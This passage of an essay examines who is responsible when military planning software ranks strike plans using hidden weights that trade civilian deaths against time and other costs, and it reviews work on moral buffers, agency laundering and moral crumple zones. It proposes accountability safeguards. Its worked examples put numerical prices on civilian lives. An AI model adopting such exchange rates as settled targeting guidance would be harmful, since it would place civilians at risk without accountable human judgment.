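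Premise 1 resembles two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a causal condition, that the person's actions contributed to the outcome, and an epistemic condition, that the person understood the situation well enough. However, people are often to blame for things they didn't know but should have found out, so a commander who never asked how her software ranks plans may well be negligent. This doesn't refute the premise, because her negligence is a failure to make a choice she should have made. It does limit the conclusion to what she chose, leaving open whether she deserves blame.

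Another challenge is the case of a commander who cannot change the weight because an administrator has locked the settings, but who knows the rate, agrees with it and approves the plan for that reason. She seems to have adopted the trade-off as her own judgment without altering anything. But she could still have rejected the plan because of the rate, so she had some control over whether the rate took effect. "Altered" should therefore cover choosing a different plan as well as changing the weight.

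On that broader reading, premise 2 is true less often. If the screen lists Plans A, B and C with their predicted results, a commander who has never heard of weights can compare them and pick Plan B. The hidden weight determines the order of the list, which may sway her, but she can still make the trade-off herself. The argument is strongest when a program discards plans before anyone sees them.

The hardest objection to answer is that the commander saw the figure of three deaths and could have refused. The proportionality rule required her to judge for herself whether three deaths were excessive for this target. If they clearly were, her ignorance of the weights would not excuse her approval.

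The objection is right about the plan, but it doesn't show that the commander chose the trade-off. Approving Plan A when the alternative is no attack differs from preferring it to Plan B. A reasonable person could accept three deaths if there were no other way to hit the target, but refuse them if most could be avoided by waiting 15 more minutes, with somewhat worse odds of success and higher aircraft losses. She could not see that the software would have offered her Plan B if the rate had been anywhere between 18 and 50 minutes per death. These judgments are also separate in law. Besides the proportionality rule, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods to minimize civilian harm. A commander who sees only one plan can judge whether its harm is excessive, but not whether a less harmful plan was available.

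The commander could recover the choice for this attack by asking for a slower plan that kills fewer people, if the software then finds Plan B. Human staffs also discard plans before a commander sees them, but a staff officer who drops a plan usually knows the mission, works for the commander and can explain the decision when she asks. If a hidden weight removed Plan B, there may be nobody in the room who knows why.

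### When refusal is the only alternative

An experiment by Faas and colleagues shows how people feel about a decision when software has narrowed their options. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI left all six available or grayed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

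Participants with a single option felt less knowledgeable than the others, less responsible for the crash, and less like a cause of it. All of them could refuse, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusal was a "pseudo-choice" because it could not resolve the situation. A commander who must stop a missile launch within half an hour may be in the same position, since refusing Plan A leaves the launcher where it is.

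The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. This should worry designers of planning software, because a commander who sees Plan A next to a near copy of it might feel that the decision was fully hers, even though the same hidden rate selected both. Her feeling of having chosen would then be poor evidence that she had chosen the trade-off. The experiment has limits, since it measured feelings among people recruited online, no lives were at stake, and the AI removed actions for being unsafe, not for scoring slightly lower.

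### Stating values in advance

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung propose a division of labor that would leave the trade-off to the commander. They split a decision into four steps: listing the options, defining their possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. Machines would handle the first three, with occasional human help, because people are bad at handling complex combinations and worse at estimating probabilities. People would keep the fourth because it involves weighing lives against a military objective.

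One suggested way to find a commander's values is to assign points and then check them against a choice. Suppose she gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 for losing a fighter jet. One attack destroys a carrier without losses and scores 1,000. Another destroys two carriers but loses two fighters, and also scores 1,000 (2,000 − 1,000). If the points reflect her values, she should be indifferent between them. If she strongly prefers the attack without losses, a fighter must be worth more to her than half a carrier, and she should change the points. Only the ratio matters, so 2 and −1 would produce the same rankings.

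The points also determine how much risk to a pilot is acceptable for a given target. DeWees and colleagues imagine a commander telling a pilot in writing that there is a 12% chance of not surviving the mission but that the target is worth it. If losing a fighter with its pilot counts as −500, that risk lowers the mission's expected score by 60 points. Software using these values would accept the risk for any target worth more than 60 points, provided the pilot was certain to destroy it.

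The test assumes that the second carrier is worth as much as the first. If sinking one carrier would end the enemy's campaign, the commander might prefer the attack without losses even though she values a fighter at exactly half the first carrier. Raising the weight on fighter losses would then be the wrong correction and would make later rankings too cautious. The staff would need to ask her about several pairs of outcomes to notice this.

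On this view, a commander who sets the weights herself is doing her job, and so can one who keeps the default, provided that she considers the rate and can adjust it. DeWees and colleagues want to prevent cases where the commander does not know the rate and the machine obscures the trade-offs and compromises the people who rely on it. They do not object to setting values in advance, even for systems that then act at machine speed, as long as the values belong to an identifiable decision-maker.

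Armed forces already work this way in some respects. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the risk she will accept, and trusts her subordinates to decide the rest. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people command increasingly autonomous machines in a similar way instead of controlling each step. A rate that software applies tomorrow can still be the colonel's, just as her order is still hers when a captain carries it out tomorrow. The comparison is imperfect because a captain can call back when the order no longer fits the situation, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

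The four steps also aren't fully separate, because choosing which of thousands of options to list already requires some judgment of value. DeWees and colleagues ask developers to show that such lists don't favor "wanton destruction", but a list could easily pass that check and still leave out Plan B.

### Fixing the balance at design time

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks people in combat are the wrong ones to decide how to balance the risks of two kinds of mistake. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he describes a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, but one may carry explosives. Soldiers could mistakenly attack a harmless van or let a dangerous one through, and reducing either risk increases the other.

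Someone has to decide how much worse it is to attack a harmless van than to let a dangerous one through. If it is nine times as bad, attacking is the better choice only when the chance that the van is dangerous exceeds 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. Santoro argues that this weighting should come from doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable officials before anyone uses the system. A soldier at a checkpoint has no more information than the software, can process less of it, and may be tired and afraid. Different soldiers would also apply different thresholds to the same van.

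Critics reply that combat is too varied for rules written beforehand. Santoro answers that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a good answer about predictions, since if the software can't tell what is in the van, the soldier may not know either. But a new situation can also change how bad each mistake is. Suppose a ceasefire starts in an hour, and killing a family by mistake would wreck it. A soldier who knows about the ceasefire has a reason to set a higher threshold for certainty than the preset one, even with no better idea of what is in the van.

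Santoro's position is the most lenient toward a commander who did not know the rate. If the defense ministry had adopted 12 minutes per death after debate and legal advice, the rate would be the ministry's choice, and she would be applying it as soldiers apply other rules. She would not have chosen it herself, but on this view she didn't need to. Santoro would worry more about a commander who set her own rate, especially during a battle.

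None of this justifies the engineer's leaving the weights at 0.25, because that number reflects no doctrine and no accountable decision. Santoro also wants operators to watch for systems that drift from their expected behavior, which is difficult if they don't know what the software is supposed to do. So even on his view, the commander should know the rate, though perhaps she shouldn't be able to change it. He supports his claims about pressure with reasoning, not an experiment, and his example is a decision made in seconds, which is different from the situation of a planning staff with six hours.

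Simpson goes further in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* and argues that a commander who uses an authorized planning system as instructed would deserve neither blame for a failure nor praise for a victory. Responsibility would lie mainly with the institutions that authorized and regulate the system. The paper's title refers to a move that helped Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert commentators, and AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Planning software may propose equally strange plans, some of them brilliant, and a commander can judge them only by the system's general record.

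The Go move was brilliant as a way of winning, a goal everyone at the board shared. AlphaGo's designers had also designed it to maximize the chance of winning and ignore the margin. Simpson notes that such a design choice would matter far more in war. A plan may surprise a commander because the software predicted something she missed, or because it is set to give civilian lives less weight than she does. A good record of predictions is a reason to trust the plan in the first case but not in the second. If that weight is hidden, she can't tell which case she is in.

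### Judgment that nobody can write down beforehand

Other writers doubt that either commanders or designers can settle these matters in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, base their case on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. They argue that this judgment depends on details nobody can fully specify beforehand, and that people acquire it only by practicing. An officer who regularly defers to software may lose it, a loss they call moral deskilling, even if the software's decisions are better.

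This view ranks the three cases differently, because it treats how the commander approves the plan as more important than who set the weights. A commander who has never heard of weights but questions the casualty estimate and asks whether the strike can wait has exercised judgment about the people near the target, while one who set the weights last month and now signs the top plan without thinking has not. Still, a commander can judge only what she sees, so if the software leaves out Plan B, even a wise one cannot compare it with Plan A.

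Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose the software, but they want officers to train both with and without it. They hold designers partly responsible for what it produces but insist that the commander must decide. Their evidence for moral deskilling is thin. They describe Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza to show how fast targeting decisions have become, but explicitly leave open whether it weakened anyone's moral judgment. Pilots do lose flying skills when automation takes over, but the idea that moral skills might fade in the same way is a guess by analogy.

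Denzel (2026), a working planner, makes a related point from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. The paper describes how staff at U.S. Forces Japan used language models, including Claude on the Maven system, to define their command's roles. The models produced a series of orderly accounts, but each was flawed, usually because it ranked one role below another that mattered just as much. More analysis could not show which role should come first. Denzel concludes that a priority is something an authority asserts rather than something analysts find in data, and that no weighting scheme can replace that assertion.

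This criticism applies strongly to keeping four equal weights, since a commander who leaves them in place because they look balanced may have put off the choice instead of making it. It applies much less to a weight she sets on purpose. If she says she will wait up to 12 minutes to avoid a death, she has stated her priority clearly. Denzel is also writing about long campaigns with conflicting purposes, and he draws on a single headquarters.

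### Who takes the blame

If Plan A kills three people, as predicted, and an inquiry begins, the commander may blame herself too little and the public may blame her too much.

Software can weaken a person's sense of responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the harm they do. The distance grows if they come to see the computer as a legitimate authority. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a program that hospitals use to predict when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but after a long run of accurate predictions, busy staff might treat its output as the default and tell themselves that the computer had decided to end life support. A commander who always approves the top plan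 could likewise come to think that the software had made the decision.

The moral buffer is a plausible idea based on related research, but Cummings did not test it directly. In a flight-simulation study that Cummings cites, people who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors from trusting automation too much. This suggests that asking a commander to write a sentence about why she accepts the rate might partly counter the buffer.

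Blaming the software can also be dishonest. Drinkall warns of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming an algorithm. A commander who set the weights and later says that the computer chose Plan A is doing this. If she did not know about the weights, she can fairly say that she never chose the rate, but she still chose the three deaths she saw on the screen.

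Outsiders tend to make the opposite mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex system fails, blame often falls on the nearest operator, who had only limited control. The operator absorbs the damage as the front of a car does in a crash, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level. The operators made matters worse by acting on misleading readings, and the press blamed human error. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, news reports focused on the pilots, although the trouble had started when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

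Blame doesn't always fall on the human operator. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island and the Air France crash with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The manufacturer was blamed for the overdoses, partly because investigators had already found the fault by the time the public heard about it. The Therac-25 also did something its designers never intended, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island and on the Air France jet largely worked as designed. A badly chosen weight is more like those two cases, since the software works as designed and the commander's signature is the easiest thing to find. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed.

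The commander's loss of power has a precedent in the Dutch student grant system, where the same shift happened decades ago and shows who gained the power. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe it in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Officials once had so much freedom that they gave women less money on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Their discretion had passed to the designers who translated the law into code and decided what its vague terms meant. This removed some prejudice, but it also gave the designers power over thousands of students they never met.

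A court later rejected the designers' interpretation of a rule on travel expenses. Students could appeal, but people near a target cannot do so before the strike, so the correction has to come from inside the armed forces.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a follow-up, argues that much of this power lies in the parameters developers use to turn legal standards into software. At the Dutch child benefits and tax agencies, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Ministers and senior managers still have the formal power to approve what developers propose, so they can't disown the result. The paper limits its claim to large agencies that handle routine cases. A military campaign with hundreds of strikes a day is worryingly similar to that kind of work, much more so than a deliberate raid.

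Blame should therefore fall on more people, though not equally. Santoro suggests extending the distinctions military law already draws between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed the approved procedure and left the weights equal in good faith deserves different treatment from one who ignored a warning about them. An official who accepted the software without asking about its rates and a commander who never wondered why it offered her only one plan could both be negligent.

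### What would make a preset weight the commander's own

Suppose the commander signs this order: "Until noon on Friday, the software may accept one more expected civilian death only if doing so saves at least 30 minutes." The order sets a weight in advance, but it still looks like her decision, and six conditions would help make it her decision.

| Condition | Who supports it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
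| A named authorizer | DeWees and colleagues, Denzel, Santoro | Someone has to answer for a price on lives and may choose a number mainly to avoid blame |
| Exchange rates in plain units | DeWees and colleagues | Staff time, and an embarrassing document if it leaks |
| Switching points on the screen | Denzel, and the practical-wisdom view | Seconds of attention, and false confidence if the predictions are poor |
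| Power to change the rate | DeWees and colleagues, and the practical-wisdom view; Santoro would restrict it | Uneven treatment of civilians, and the temptation to adjust the rate until a favored plan wins |
| A record | DeWees and colleagues, Bovens and Zouridis | Secure storage, and officers who write with the inquiry in mind |
| An expiry date | The practical-wisdom view | Repeated reviews, some at bad moments |

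The commander who approves the plan need not be the person who authorizes the rate. If a higher headquarters sets the rate, the choice is the headquarters', and the commander shares in it only if she knows the rate and accepts it.

Plain units matter because few commanders would recognize their own decision if the same order were given in the software's terms, as a civilian weight of about 0.45 with the other three weights equal.

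At 30 minutes per death, Plan B ranks first, and the switching points would show the commander how far the rate could move before Plan A or Plan C ranked first instead. This addresses the complaint that she could not see what a different rate would have offered, so the switching points do the most to meet the displacement argument. Denzel similarly wants staffs to show commanders where each proposed plan breaks down. Few officers would study these figures for every strike in a busy campaign, but a program could highlight only the strikes where the current rate is close to a switching point.

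The three positions differ most on whether commanders should be able to change the rate. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to keep that power, while Santoro fears what people do under pressure. The experiment by Clare and colleagues gives him some support, since a few participants who could adjust the priorities broke the rules of engagement. One compromise is to lock the rate during an operation but let the commander choose a lower-ranked plan. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses for a similar purpose, so that citizens can bring unusual circumstances to an official when the software makes no allowance for them. In a headquarters, any officer who noticed something the rate did not account for, such as the coming ceasefire, could refer the plan to the authorizer, although during some attacks there won't be time to do so.

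The record should show an inquiry who set the rate and why. Bovens and Zouridis would go further and open such decision rules to the public, but an army has to keep its rates from the enemy. Auditors with security clearance could check the rates instead. But that would ask a lot of the people who live near the targets, who would have to trust those auditors.

The expiry date is the best answer to the worry that nobody can judge a situation beforehand, because it keeps the time between the judgment and its use short. It also means someone must decide what the software does if nobody has renewed the order by noon on Friday. The software shouldn't quietly return to the vendor's default, because the commander would again not know the rate. It could show a varied set of unranked plans with their predicted results until someone sets a new rate. If an attack were under way at noon, the duty officer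 could extend the old rate for a few hours under the officer's own name.
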